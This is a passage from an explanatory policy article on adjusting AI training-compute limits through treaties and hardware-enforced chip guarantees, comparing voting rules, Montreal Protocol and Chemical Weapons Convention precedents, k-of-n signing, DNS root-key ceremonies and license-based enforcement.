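A dissenting state cannot opt out of a new threshold. Members outside the council cannot vote on it, although they can recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years. A state can leave the agreement with 12 months' notice, but it must give up or permanently disable its covered clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. Other states could still act against it, with military force as a last resort, if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence.

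Another version of the draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, keeps the same training limits and 30-day emergency power but has very different voting rules. It appears on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The treaty's council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten that the parties elect. If the council can't reach consensus on a change within 24 hours, a simple majority of those present and voting decides.

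None of the 15 members has a veto, and a simple majority can change the global limit. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough. Oddly, exempting a particular activity, such as medical AI, is harder than raising the limit for everyone, because an exemption needs a two-thirds majority.

The two-member council is probably easier for Washington and Beijing to accept, since neither could be outvoted. Scher and colleagues also argue that requiring consensus protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them. Consensus does make a cap harder to raise, but it also makes it harder to lower. Because a fixed cap weakens as training methods improve, blocking a cut has much the same effect as relaxing the cap. Scher and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. After one year of deadlock, a 10^24 FLOP cap would therefore allow models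 as capable as those that took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train a year earlier.

The proposal would also restrict research into better training methods. A deadlock on the council will do little harm if that works, but if it fails, the parties will need to lower the cap often, and any one government will be able to block them. Adding members to the council would make the agreement more representative, but each new member would also have a veto.

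### Chips the treaty doesn't cover

Whatever its voting rule, a treaty body can update only chips that have a guarantee processor, and it can't physically stop a state with its own factories from making chips without one. The parties therefore need a second threshold that defines which chips must have the processor. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* recommends that the parties monitor and renegotiate thresholds of this kind.

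Suppose the treaty copies the US export-control threshold and covers chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. A state that disliked the training limit could make chips rated at 4,700. About 3,400 of them would match the combined speed of 1,000 H100s, and none would enforce the limit. The other parties could propose lowering the threshold to 4,000, but that state would have reason to object. Even if it agreed, a signed file couldn't add a guarantee processor to chips already made.

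The body described in the report would try to reduce this problem by inspecting production and keeping registers of chip factories, relevant chips and data centers. States could still own AI chips without the mechanism if they registered them. National intelligence agencies would search for hidden stockpiles. According to the report, some people would still get small amounts of unregistered computing power, but the system would probably still govern the most powerful models.

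Scher and colleagues avoid part of the problem by defining covered clusters instead of covered chips. A group of weak chips counts as a covered cluster once its combined speed or memory exceeds that of 16 H100s. They chose this size to fit their training limits. Under optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but need two years to reach 10^24.

This definition would also become outdated. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the parties would have to cut the permitted cluster from 16 H100s to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years to hold capability constant. After three years, a single H100 would exceed the limit. Scher and colleagues warn that consumer computers could eventually become dangerous if the trend continued. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and don't think anyone should.

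For now, the treaty body's best leverage over a chip-making state would be the supply chain. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, that ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines, and that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors. The MIRI draft would use this concentration by halting AI chip production at any factory inspectors couldn't monitor. Transfers of AI chipmaking equipment between parties would need the consent of the whole Executive Council.

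That leverage may not last. China already has a growing domestic supply chain that makes some notable AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect factory controls to weaken as compute thresholds fall, because a smaller, less advanced factory could then make enough chips to break the rules.

### Agreements that already revise technical details

Governments already let international bodies change some technical rules without negotiating a new treaty. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has the closest equivalent to an adjustable threshold. Its parties can tighten the phase-out schedule for a chemical it already covers through an "adjustment", which needs no ratification.

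The protocol's secretariat must circulate a proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that considers it. If the parties try and fail to reach consensus, they can adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds vote, which must include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting. The adjustment binds all parties, with no opt-out, six months after they receive formal notice of it, unless they choose another date. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

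The parties used both procedures in London in June 1990. The original protocol had required a 50% cut in the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the decade. An adjustment changed this to a complete phase-out by 2000 and took effect in March 1991. The amendment, which added chemicals such as carbon tetrachloride, did not take effect until August 1992.

That amendment also changed the voting rule. Until then, the two-thirds majority had to include countries responsible for at least half of the parties' consumption of the chemicals. A chip treaty that weighted votes by computing power in the same way would give the United States close to a veto. Separate majorities for states that make advanced chips and states that only buy them would be closer to the current Montreal rule.

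Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can propose a technical change to its annexes, which include the lists of controlled chemicals. A 41-member Executive Council then makes a recommendation. If the council recommends the change and no member objects within 90 days, the change passes. If a member objects, the proposal goes to a conference of all the members, which can adopt it by a two-thirds majority if consensus fails. An approved change normally binds all members 180 days after they are notified of the approval.

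The United States, Canada and the Netherlands used this procedure in October 2018 to propose adding Novichok nerve agents to the strictest list, after attackers had used one to poison people in Salisbury, England. The council recommended the change in January 2019, but Russia, which had made a rival proposal, objected. The conference adopted additions from both proposals by consensus in November 2019, and they took effect in June 2020.

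The whole process took about 20 months, which is reasonable for a list of chemicals. But if the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, a training limit would weaken more than sixfold in that time. Scher and colleagues suggest that their draft could borrow the convention's distinction between amendments and technical changes, but it would need shorter deadlines.

The Wassenaar Arrangement, which isn't a treaty, gives its members much more freedom. Its 42 member states coordinate export controls on weapons and on technology with both civilian and military uses. They update their shared control lists by consensus, usually once a year, and each state then decides whether and when to change its own rules. The lists have long included speed thresholds for computers.

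Any member can block a change to the lists. Russia has reportedly blocked many proposed additions since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In September 2024 the United States introduced its own controls on quantum computers and some advanced chipmaking equipment, and allowed exports without a license to certain countries that had adopted matching rules. China has never been a member, so even if all the members agreed, their decision would leave out one of the two countries that matter most to a chip agreement.

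| Arrangement | Who can propose a change | Approval needed | When it binds | Can a dissenter opt out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues' draft | The Director-General | No veto by the United States or China | Immediately for 30 days in an emergency; otherwise no set time | No |
| If Anyone Builds It's draft | The Director-General | Consensus, or a simple majority after 24 hours | Immediately for 30 days in an emergency; otherwise no set time | The threshold rules provide no opt-out |
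| Montreal Protocol adjustment | Any party | Consensus, or two-thirds with majorities of both groups | Normally six months after notice | No |
| Chemical Weapons Convention annex change | Any member | No objection, or a conference decision | Normally 180 days after notice | No |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Any member | Consensus | When each member changes its own rules | Yes |

### When chips obey the vote

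None of these arrangements has had to govern equipment that applies a new threshold automatically. The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues wouldn't at first either, because inspectors would do most of the checking. They expect that secure on-chip mechanisms may need another two to five years of development.

The Montreal Protocol's distinction between adjustments and amendments would suit on-chip limits well because it resembles the split between a signed parameter file and firmware. An adjustment could move the limit within the range that the firmware accepts. The parties would need both an amendment and new firmware to change that range or to count something other than FLOP.

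Notice periods would be easy to copy, since the file could include a start date, but they would have to be much shorter, or the parties would have to choose a limit suited to the date it takes effect. A year's notice would also give developers time to rush through training runs that the new limit will forbid.

A sudden cut in the threshold creates the opposite problem, because it may put a developer's lawful run over the limit partway through. Under the MIRI draft, a party that discovers a run above the threshold must halt it until the technical body lets it resume, but the draft has no separate rule for a run that was within the limit when it began. An inspector could let the developer save its work while the technical body considered the case, but a chip would need to be programmed in advance to allow this.

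Exemptions need similar preparation. The Montreal Protocol let countries continue using CFCs for essential purposes, such as asthma inhalers, after the general phase-out. A treaty body could likewise sign a higher limit for named chips at a particular hospital or laboratory. It would then have to make sure nobody used those chips for something else.

Majority voting is the hardest feature to carry over, because states now keep some control after they lose a vote. When the Montreal parties adopt an adjustment, each government still has to apply it to its own companies, and a government that falls behind can explain itself and ask for help. National courts can also limit a decision's effect. In 2006, a US federal appeals court ruled that the parties' later decisions on exemptions for the pesticide methyl bromide were not binding law in American courts. The judges were concerned about letting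 an international body make US law.

A chip that applied the number immediately would remove this stage. Governments that accept majority votes on CFCs might then insist on a veto over training limits, especially if their own companies or armed forces depended on the chips. The 15-member council would be good at avoiding deadlock, but the United States or China seems very unlikely to let six other countries slow its data centers overnight. A longer delay before a new limit took effect might make majority voting more acceptable, but the old limit would stay in place during the delay.

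The silence rule from the Chemical Weapons Convention looks more promising. Under it, a government could not block a routine cut by ignoring it, and an objection would lead to a vote instead of ending the matter. The 90-day wait would be too long for an urgent change, but the parties could shorten it.

Wassenaar's national discretion would work poorly for on-chip limits. If every state could choose its own limit, the chips would need location checks, and developers could still move their training to the most permissive country. Under a consensus rule, one state's objection would leave the old limit on every chip. Other states could still pass stricter laws at home, as the United States did with quantum computers, but they couldn't change the limit on the chips without a valid signature.

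The Director-General's 30-day emergency power would suit on-chip enforcement especially well, because the new limit could expire automatically. But the Director-General would need a signing key that worked before the council had met, and anyone who stole or misused an unrestricted key could also raise the limit. To prevent this, the firmware could be designed to accept only temporary reductions from that key and to require the council's approval for any increase or permanent change.

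## Councils whose members must sign jointly

If a treaty body keeps a single signing key, its voting rules work only as long as whoever controls the key follows them. An official could sign a limit that the members had voted down, and every chip would accept it. To prevent this, each member can hold its own key, and the chips can reject any change signed by too few members. Under this rule, called k-of-n approval, any k of the n authorized signers can make a change.

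Joint signatures are common elsewhere (some cryptocurrency wallets require them to release money), but nobody seems to have built a version for governing AI chips. Ansari looked at a similar scheme, in which several parties would have to approve each large training run before it started, and rated it speculative. There was no prototype, and nobody had settled how to select the signatories or what to do if one didn't respond.

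### How a chip counts signatures

Petrie and Aarne set out the procedure as a short program. The chip stores a list of authorized signers, a public key for each of them, and the number k. An update arrives with a bundle of signatures, each labeled with a signer's name. The guarantee processor then works through these steps:

1. It computes the hash of the update.
2. It takes the next signature and discards it if the named signer is not on the list.
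3. It also discards the signature if it has already counted that signer.
4. It checks the signature against the hash, using the signer's stored public key, and adds the signer to its tally if they match.
5. It accepts the update as soon as the tally reaches k. If the signatures run out first, it rejects the update.

Suppose the signers are A, B, C, D and E, and three of them must sign (k = 3). A file that lowers the training limit from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP arrives with two signatures from A and one each from B, C and F. The chip counts A and B once each. It doesn't count F, who isn't on the list, or C, who signed an earlier draft that set the limit at 5 × 10^25, so the signature doesn't match this file's hash. That leaves two valid signers, so the limit stays at 10^26 until C, D or E signs the final version.

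The duplicate check prevents A from passing the update alone by attaching three copies of its own signature. The hash means members must agree on exactly the same file, so a council can't approve a cut in principle and leave the details to its staff.

The program can require different numbers of signatures for different changes, such as three for a new limit within the permitted range and four for new firmware. An update can also change k or the list of signers. If any three of the five members can edit the list, they can remove the other two. If all five must agree, the others cannot expel a member, but one lost key would freeze the list permanently.

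This assumes that nobody can replace the program that counts the signatures. With ordinary Secure Boot, the chip maker's signature is enough to install new firmware, including firmware that ignores the council. The guarantee processor would therefore also have to apply the k-of-n rule to its own firmware updates.

Each chip would need the members' correct public keys from the start, because a maker that secretly installed its own keys instead would control their votes. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes building the public keys into the chip's circuitry, which makes them harder to misconfigure, and taking apart a sample of finished chips to look for unauthorized changes. But nobody can replace a built-in key if a thief steals the matching private key or a member leaves. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches, so that one theft would affect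 only some chips.

### Imposing and blocking

If a change needs signatures from k of a council's n members, blocking it takes n − k + 1 refusals, which leave fewer than k members to sign. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the companion report on international security, gives the number as n − k. This is one too few, because n − k is the number of members the council can do without. With five members and k = 4, the report's formula implies that one member can block a change, but the other four can still pass it.

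The table compares three rules for a council of five. The last two columns assume that each member has a 10% chance of refusing or failing to sign a given change, and that each key has a 10% chance of being stolen, all independently.

| Signatures required | Refusals needed to block | Lost keys the council can survive | Chance that a change passes | Chance that thieves get enough keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
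| 3 of 5 | 3 | 2 | 99% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 1 | 92% | 0.05% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 0 | 59% | 0.001% |

Requiring four signatures instead of three makes a successful theft about 19 times less likely and reduces reliability only slightly. Requiring a fifth would further reduce the already small risk of theft, but more than 40% of changes would then fail. The 10% figures are invented, and governments rarely refuse at random, but requiring all but one member to sign still looks like a good compromise unless a member insists on a veto.

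The best value of k also depends on what happens if nobody signs. A high k protects chip owners from sudden new restrictions if the old limit stays in place by default, but it makes a shutdown easier if the chips stop working by default. For operating licenses, Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest that one signature from any of several major states could be enough. With five such states and k = 1, all five would have to refuse before a data center lost its license. The same council could require four signatures to lower the training limit and only one to keep the chips running.

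### Unanimity or a supermajority

Aarne and Petrie prefer a small group of approvers, probably major states or blocs, all of whom must sign every new ruleset. No government could then use the chips for its own political aims unless every other approver agreed. A government also could not abandon the rules overnight, because it could not rewrite them alone. It could start making chips without guarantee processors, but that would take time, and other states could react.

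The drawback of joint signing is that the most risk-tolerant member whose signature is needed decides how strict the rules can become. Suppose the limit is 10^26 FLOP, and five members consider the highest safe limit to be 10^24, 3 × 10^24, 10^25, 5 × 10^25 and 10^26. Each will sign a cut as long as the new limit is no lower than their own figure. If three signatures are enough, the council can cut the limit to 10^25. If it needs four, it can cut the limit only to 5 × 10^25, and if it needs all five, it can't cut the limit at all. Requiring unanimity also makes a limit harder to raise, so the members' most important negotiation may be over the initial limit.

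Adding approvers protects more states against abuse, but it also slows agreement and may bring in members who are more tolerant of risk. If each of ten members independently had a 10% chance of not signing, a council that required every signature would pass only 35% of its changes.

A veto could also protect a state that cheats. If a member found a flaw that let it evade the limit on many of its own chips, it could refuse to sign the repair and remain the only state free of the rules. Aarne and Petrie think that even the possibility of this could make an enforced ruleset unacceptable to important states. Under a four-of-five rule, the cheating state would need another member to refuse as well. The council might also want to let fewer members approve security repairs, but a chip can't easily verify that an update is only a repair, since firmware that fixes a flaw could also remove the training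 limit.

Some people might welcome a strong veto. Aarne and Petrie describe the argument that AI development could affect all of humanity and should therefore proceed only with the consent of every major stakeholder. Such a veto would be more practical if it covered only chips used for research and development, not those that run finished models in critical systems.

A council could instead require a supermajority, which would let it act despite one objector but would also let the other members act against that objector. Aarne and Petrie warn that a controlling group could write a rule to slow down a type of chip or AI model used mainly by one state, perhaps because of a political dispute or to force a leading AI developer to share its technology. A guarantee processor can check whether enough members signed such a rule, but not whether the rule is fair.

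Major powers would therefore try to secure enough votes to block changes on their own, which would give them a veto in practice. Aarne and Petrie give two reasons these powers might accept less than a veto. First, a supermajority could stop one state from gaining too much power, and governments might want that protection if they didn't know which state it would be used against. Second, if the chips had a baseline ruleset, an outvoted state could fall back on the uses those rules permitted.

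Neither reason seems likely to persuade the United States or China. Both know they are among the leaders in AI, so they can guess that a majority would want to restrain them. Aarne and Petrie themselves expect major states to reject a fallback that keeps them out of frontier research indefinitely.

### Who gets a seat

Members don't need equal votes. Suppose a council has ten votes and needs eight to pass a change:

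| Member | Votes | Can block alone? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 3 | Yes |
| China | 3 | Yes |
| European Union | 2 | No |
| Bloc of smaller states | 1 | No |
| Chip maker | 1 | No |

A change needs eight of the ten votes, so any three votes can block it. The United States and China have three votes each, which gives each a veto. The European Union has two votes and no veto, because the other members still have eight votes without it. The formula n − k, total votes minus votes required, would incorrectly give it one. The two single-vote members matter only when the European Union refuses to sign, because a change then needs both of them. The chip would have to store each signer's number of votes, since the program that Petrie and Aarne describe counts every signer once.

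A council of only powerful states would give smaller ones little reason to cooperate. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a bloc of smaller states could act as one approver. The bloc could control its key through a k-of-n rule, for example by requiring 11 of its 20 members to agree before it signed. On a council that needed unanimity, ten of those states could block a worldwide change by refusing. This would give them real influence, but also give larger powers a reason to pressure or pay them.

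A state could also divide its votes among several independent representatives, who might disagree with one another. Aarne and Petrie doubt that this would last, because the government would have an incentive to make them vote the same way.

They also think that some large multinational companies might have enough leverage to negotiate a vote on the council. A chip maker would be useful there because its engineers could spot a faulty update that diplomats might miss. But it would also be voting on restrictions that could reduce its sales, and a cloud company or AI developer would have a similar conflict of interest.

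A maker can contribute its expertise without voting on thresholds. The council could require the maker's signature on new firmware, where a mistake could disable thousands of chips, but not on threshold changes within a range the maker had already tested. The maker could still stall new firmware, but it couldn't delay a routine change from 10^26 to 10^25 by asking for more testing.

### The domain-name root

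The internet's Domain Name System (DNS) already depends on a key that several people must unlock together. DNS translates names such as example.org into the numeric addresses that computers use. Digital signatures let a computer check that an address is genuine, and each level of the system certifies the keys of the level below. The root key is at the top, and ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the system, keeps it in guarded hardware in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California.

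IANA, the part of ICANN's work that manages the DNS root zone, requires three of seven "crypto officers" to take part before anyone can use the zone's key-signing key (*Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy*, 2025). The officers must come from separate organizations and have no affiliation with ICANN, its subsidiary PTI or Verisign, the company that maintains the root's records.

The officers normally meet four times a year for a key ceremony. Staff open the safes, and the officers use physical keys to open boxes inside, which hold the smart cards that activate the hardware. An officer's account, APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), describes checking seals and serial numbers and making sure everyone follows the procedure exactly. The policy sets the same PIN, 11223344, for every card, so the protection comes from the safes, boxes and witnesses. ICANN tries to bring at least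 four officers in case one can't complete the job, according to IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles*, and an outside auditor also attends.

A stricter rule protects the key that unlocks the backups. Seven people each hold a share, and any five can reconstruct the key. A common method of secret sharing hides the secret in a curve. In the simplest case, where two shares are enough, the curve is a straight line and the secret is the height where it crosses the vertical axis. If the secret is 7 and the line is y = 7 + 3x, three people could hold the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two points determine the line and reveal the 7, but with only one point, the secret could be any number. A five-share version uses a curve that takes five points to determine. Real systems use much larger numbers and arithmetic that wraps around.

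The three-of-seven rule makes it hard to block use of the root key, since five officers would have to refuse. This suits the ceremony because the officers don't choose what they sign. According to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023), Verisign prepares the file a month or two beforehand, and the file lists the keys that the system will use in the next quarter. The officers guard against improper use of the root key, but the bigger practical risk is that too few of them turn up. A council that chose thresholds would need a higher quorum, because two separate groups of three could sign contradictory limits.

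In 2020, a jammed safe lock delayed the ceremony for the first time in ten years, and a locksmith spent two working days drilling out the lock, according to The Register (2020). The pandemic then stopped most of the officers from traveling to the next ceremony, due in April. Without new signatures, DNS checks would have started failing worldwide in July.

ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020) ranked four options, from a normal ceremony to suspending signatures. Only three of the seven Culpeper officers lived in the United States, so a ceremony there with only domestic officers would have failed if one of them fell ill. ICANN moved the event to El Segundo, whose officers lived in places including Mauritius, Russia and Uruguay. Domain Incite reported that four of them mailed their keys to different staff members in tamper-evident bags. On April 23, seven people carried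 out the ceremony while the officers watched online, according to ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19*. They produced nine months of signatures instead of three, so that nobody would have to meet again that year.

ICANN handled the emergency openly, and auditors have found no exceptions in the root key system for 16 consecutive years, according to IANA (2026). But for one ceremony, staff of a single organization held enough of the officers' keys to use the root key on their own. Computers checking the signatures couldn't detect this, because the officers' cards unlock one root key, which produces the same kind of signature whoever uses them.

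A chip that checked each member's own signature would detect when members were missing. Staff could not sign for them unless the members handed over their signing keys. This protects better against a takeover, but the council would need an emergency procedure before it locked the rule into the chips. ICANN had one because it had designed its sites to allow staff-only ceremonies after a disaster, and an internal committee could amend the policy without formal public comment.

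In 2008, the US government considered something closer to a council of independent institutions. Under *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, one of its options for the root, several organizations would each have held a share of the key. The system that began operating in 2010 instead gave the key to ICANN, with outside individuals as a check on it. States that distrust each other would probably want something more like the rejected option, since they would not let one organization's staff guard all the keys.

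The root also shows that replacing a widely trusted key can take years. ICANN created a new root key in 2024, made it available to DNS systems in January 2025 and began signing with it on October 11, 2026. The change went as planned, although ICANN received reports of some affected systems, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry. ICANN will revoke the old key in January 2027. A chip council could probably replace a member's key faster, because it would have fewer kinds of devices to update, but it would still need a period in which chips recognized both keys.

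### Independence and judgment

A quorum offers much less protection when its members answer to the same authority. If the five signers include the US government, Nvidia and an American cloud company, a three-of-five rule could let the government pass a change without any foreign signature, because it may be able to compel both companies to sign. The guarantee processor would accept the update because it had three valid signatures.

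Shared equipment causes a similar problem. In the earlier example, thieves had only a 0.05% chance of stealing four of five keys, because each theft was independent of the others. If all five members stored their keys in the same model of security device, and there was a 10% chance that thieves would find a flaw that exposed every key, the chance of losing all five would be at least 10%. Raising k from three to five wouldn't help. Members could reduce this risk by buying devices from different suppliers and keeping their keys in different countries.

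Joint signing at least creates a record of who approved each change. It's harder to prove that a member didn't sign something. Petrie and Aarne say this would probably take hardware-backed evidence from every device that holds a copy of the member's key.

Even fully independent members can all approve a mistaken limit. Suppose a council wants to hold capability constant for two years and lowers its limit assuming that the compute needed for a given result halves every 8.4 months. If that compute actually fell sixfold a year, the new limit would be about five times too high. The chips would enforce it whether three members had signed it or all five.

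## How a changed threshold reaches chips already in use

Suppose a council of five governments agrees to lower the training limit from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP. All five must sign any new ruleset, an arrangement that *Part III* of the flexHEG series (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes as simple and probably workable. The chips will still allow 10^26 until someone writes the new limit into a file, collects the five signatures, and gets the file onto the chips, whose owners may prefer the old limit.

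### From the decision to the chip

Nobody has yet taken an AI chip through this process. The steps below combine normal practice for signed firmware with what the flexHEG design would need.

| Step | Who needs authority | Record that should remain |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | The council chooses the limit, and its engineers write the file | The decision, the reasons for it and every draft of the file |
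| Testing | A laboratory that all five members trust | The test workloads, the results and any known faults |
| Public review | An office that can send the draft back | The comments and the replies |
| Signing | The holder of each member's key | The file's hash, each signature and any refusal |
| Distribution | Nobody in particular | When and where the council published the file |
| Installation | The data center's operator | Each chip's old and new version, with the date |
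| Proof | An inspector with a right to demand reports | The chips' signed reports and a list of chips that sent none |

The file that changes the limit needs to contain the new number, a version number higher than the last one (say 43, replacing 42), a start date, a definition of what the chips should count, and an instruction for training runs already in progress. If a run has reached 6 × 10^25 FLOP when the new limit takes effect, the chips could stop it at once, let the developer save the model and then stop, or let the run finish under the old limit. The last option disrupts developers least, but it gives them a reason to start large runs the day before the new limit takes effect.

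Testers would probably use a limit much smaller than 10^25 FLOP, because a cluster of 10,000 chips would need more than 11 days to reach that threshold. A hundred chips would reach 10^20 FLOP in about 17 minutes, and the testers could check that the run stopped there. They should sign test files with a separate key that chips in ordinary data centers don't accept. In 2021, Nvidia disabled its own mining limiter by releasing a test driver that customers' cards accepted as genuine.

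Mathematical proof could supplement testing for the firmware that reads the file. In *flexHEG*, a talk on what such hardware must be able to do, Dalrymple (2025) cited a 2013–2017 US military research program. In his view, it showed that programmers can write software with no exploitable bugs. He was less sure that anyone could fully protect the hardware from physical attack. A proof also wouldn't catch a mistyped threshold, such as 10^24 instead of 10^25.

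**Public review.** Outsiders might catch that mistake if the council published the draft. Dalrymple makes disclosure a condition of the whole design. He argues that owners should be able to trust that their chips will restrict them only under policies they can read, and that no authority should have a secret way to shut down a data center. He allows some confidential data inside a policy, such as the contents of a security test, but that reason for secrecy doesn't apply to a limit on training compute.

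Before signing, each member should compute the file's hash on its own equipment, because a member that relies on another's computer might sign a different file from the one it read. The chips then reject the file if any of the five signatures is missing.

The file containing the new threshold can travel by any route, including a website, a satellite broadcast or a memory stick. Anyone may pass it on, but altering it would invalidate its signatures. The council should record when it published the file, in case an owner later claims to have had no warning.

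**Installation.** The guarantee processor checks the signatures, confirms that the new version number, 43, is higher than the stored one, and replaces the old limit. Operators would probably update a large cluster in stages, so for a while some chips would allow 10^26 FLOP and others 10^25. Under the flexHEG counting method, the updated chips would stop participating in a shared run at 10^25 FLOP while the others continued. An operator who wanted to evade the new limit would therefore avoid using both groups in the same run.

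To check that chips have adopted a new threshold, an inspector sends each one a fresh random number. The chip replies with a signed statement containing that number, its version and the hash of its ruleset. Because the number is different each time, an owner can't reuse an old reply. The inspector then compares the replies with a register of chips. If 9,700 of 10,000 registered chips report the new version, the inspector still has to find out what happened to the other 300.

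### Why voluntary installation isn't enough

Voluntary updates are enough for a council that only wants reports, because each report shows which version a chip is running. A council that wants to enforce a new limit needs more, because, as Aarne and Petrie point out, owners will accept an update that gives them more options but can ignore one that takes options away. If the council raised the limit to 10^27, developers near the old limit would install the update within hours.

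The council could instead require owners to prove which version they run and punish those who fall behind. Aarne and Petrie think this could work in some cases but describe two ways to cheat. If chips can return to older versions, a state can install version 43, prove it, and then quietly go back to 42. Rollback protection prevents this, but it gives each state an incentive to update last. If a state delays until its rivals have installed version 43, they can't go back, and it alone can still train above 10^25 FLOP.

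### Licenses that name a version

In *Part II* of the series, Petrie and Aarne (2025) propose solving this with the expiring operating license described earlier, which specifies the oldest version it will work with. Suppose licenses last 90 days and the provider starts requiring version 43 on July 1. An owner who renewed on June 30 can keep using version 42 until September 28. After that, every new license requires at least version 43, so the owner must install the 10^25 limit or the chip will stop working.

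The chip needs a trustworthy way to tell when 90 days have passed. A secure clock does this directly, as long as the owner can't stop it or set it back. A counter of clock cycles is simpler, but it only advances while the chip is running. An owner could leave chips idle so that a 90-day license issued in June still permitted 10^26 FLOP runs the following year. Petrie and Aarne suggest that usage reports might reduce this risk.

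None of this needs an internet connection. Some operators will want to isolate their chips completely, either to protect trade secrets or to contain a dangerous model. They could carry licenses in by hand or use a data diode, a one-way device that would let licenses in without letting any data out. Inspectors would have to visit such a facility to check its version, because it couldn't send out proof.

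Petrie's more secure off-switch design doesn't fit this arrangement. Each of its thousands of security blocks generates a random number that the license provider must sign. This prevents anyone from reusing a license, but the random numbers have to leave the building. With 10,000 blocks, a chip would send out about 160 kilobytes at each renewal, enough to hide stolen data in. The blocks also start with no allowance whenever the chip powers on, so a data center that lost power and communications together would stay idle until somebody delivered new licenses.

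If any of several major states can issue licenses, as the flexHEG proposal suggests, a state that disliked version 43 could keep issuing licenses with a minimum version of 42. To prevent this, the council would have to control the minimum version, and individual states could control only renewal.

### Three months or ten minutes

The table shows how much computing a cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, could do before its licenses ran out and it had to accept a new limit.

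| License length | Renewals a year | Most compute before the new limit applies |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | About 4 | 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 30 days | About 12 | 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 7 days | About 52 | 6.0 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 1 day | 365 | 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 10 minutes | About 52,600 | 6.0 × 10^21 FLOP |

With a three-month license, the cluster could perform nearly eight times as much computation as the new limit allows before that limit applied to it. The license would have to be shorter than about 12 days to prevent a developer of this size from starting and finishing a 10^25 FLOP run before the new limit applied.

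Testing and review before the signing add to the delay. If they took two months, the last chips would update five months after the council's decision. With a halving time of eight months, 10^25 FLOP would by then provide about 54% more effective compute than when the council chose that threshold.

Short licenses make the owner more dependent on the provider. Petrie suggests that licenses last for days, so that operators have time to restore a broken connection or find another route. Early renewal also helps, since an owner who receives a fresh seven-day license every morning can keep running through an outage of nearly a week. But early renewal doesn't make a changed limit take effect sooner, because the last license issued before the change still runs for seven days. A provider that gives an isolated site a year's worth of licenses in advance can't change that site's limit for a year.

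Dalrymple wants policies to be updatable perhaps every ten minutes, so that a government could respond to an AI catastrophe while it was happening. A broadcast could easily deliver a small signed file that often, even through a data diode. Forcing its installation within ten minutes is much harder, because the chips would have to stop whenever they went ten minutes without a message, and a cut cable could halt a data center. If licenses lasted longer, cooperative owners would still get the emergency rule in minutes, but a hostile owner could block it until the license ran out.

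A ten-minute change also leaves no time for public comment and very little for testing. The council could test and publish a few emergency rulesets in advance, including one with a very low training limit, and leave them unsigned until it needed them.

### When the signers disagree

Aarne and Petrie would have rulesets expire too, normally after three months but perhaps after one month for the earliest versions, when engineers are most likely to find bugs. Each update would specify its own lifetime. Lifetimes could lengthen as the firmware matured, then shorten if AI development sped up. When a ruleset expired, the device would lock down or fall back to a baseline ruleset.

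Suppose version 43 expires on September 30 and the five governments can't agree on version 44. On October 1, every governed chip locks, even though nobody broke a rule or wanted that to happen.

This prospect gives each member a powerful threat. One government could refuse to sign version 44 until the others dropped a trade restriction or shared some technology. Aarne and Petrie worry most about a government that has secretly found a way around the mechanism on its own chips. By refusing to sign, it could shut down its rivals' data centers while keeping its own running.

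The proposed remedy is to let a smaller group extend the current ruleset. All five members must still sign a new limit, but a majority, or even one member, can extend the old one for another three months. This stops one member from using a refusal to sign as leverage over the others, but an unchanged limit still becomes looser in effect over time. If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, each three-month extension permits about 30% more effective compute. Members who want a looser limit can therefore let the talks fail and sign extensions.

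Extensions also create a new way to cheat. After all five governments sign version 43, one of them could secretly sign an extension of version 42 for its own data centers. The chips there would have a valid extension and no way to detect that a newer ruleset exists, so they would continue to allow 10^26 FLOP.

Requiring more signatures for an extension makes this harder, but it brings back the hostage problem. For a council of five, the numbers are:

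| Signatures needed to extend | Members who must refuse before chips lock | Members who must collude to extend secretly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 |

The two right-hand columns always add up to six, so more protection against one danger means less against the other. A majority of three is the natural compromise for five members, but majority rule works less well for a very small council. With three members and a majority of two, any two can threaten to lock the chips unless the third gives in. Aarne and Petrie note that some people would welcome this leverage if a group used it to demand stronger safety rules or a fairer share of AI's benefits.

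Remote proof of each chip's version would expose a secret extension on any chip that inspectors know about. Combined with rollback protection, it would also prevent a chip that had reported version 43 from returning to an earlier one. But rollback protection doesn't affect a chip that never installed the new version, and a government can claim that chips it moved to a hidden data center were lost in transit. If a state with 200,000 chips reported 5% of them lost, the missing 10,000 could finish a 10^26 FLOP run in 116 days.

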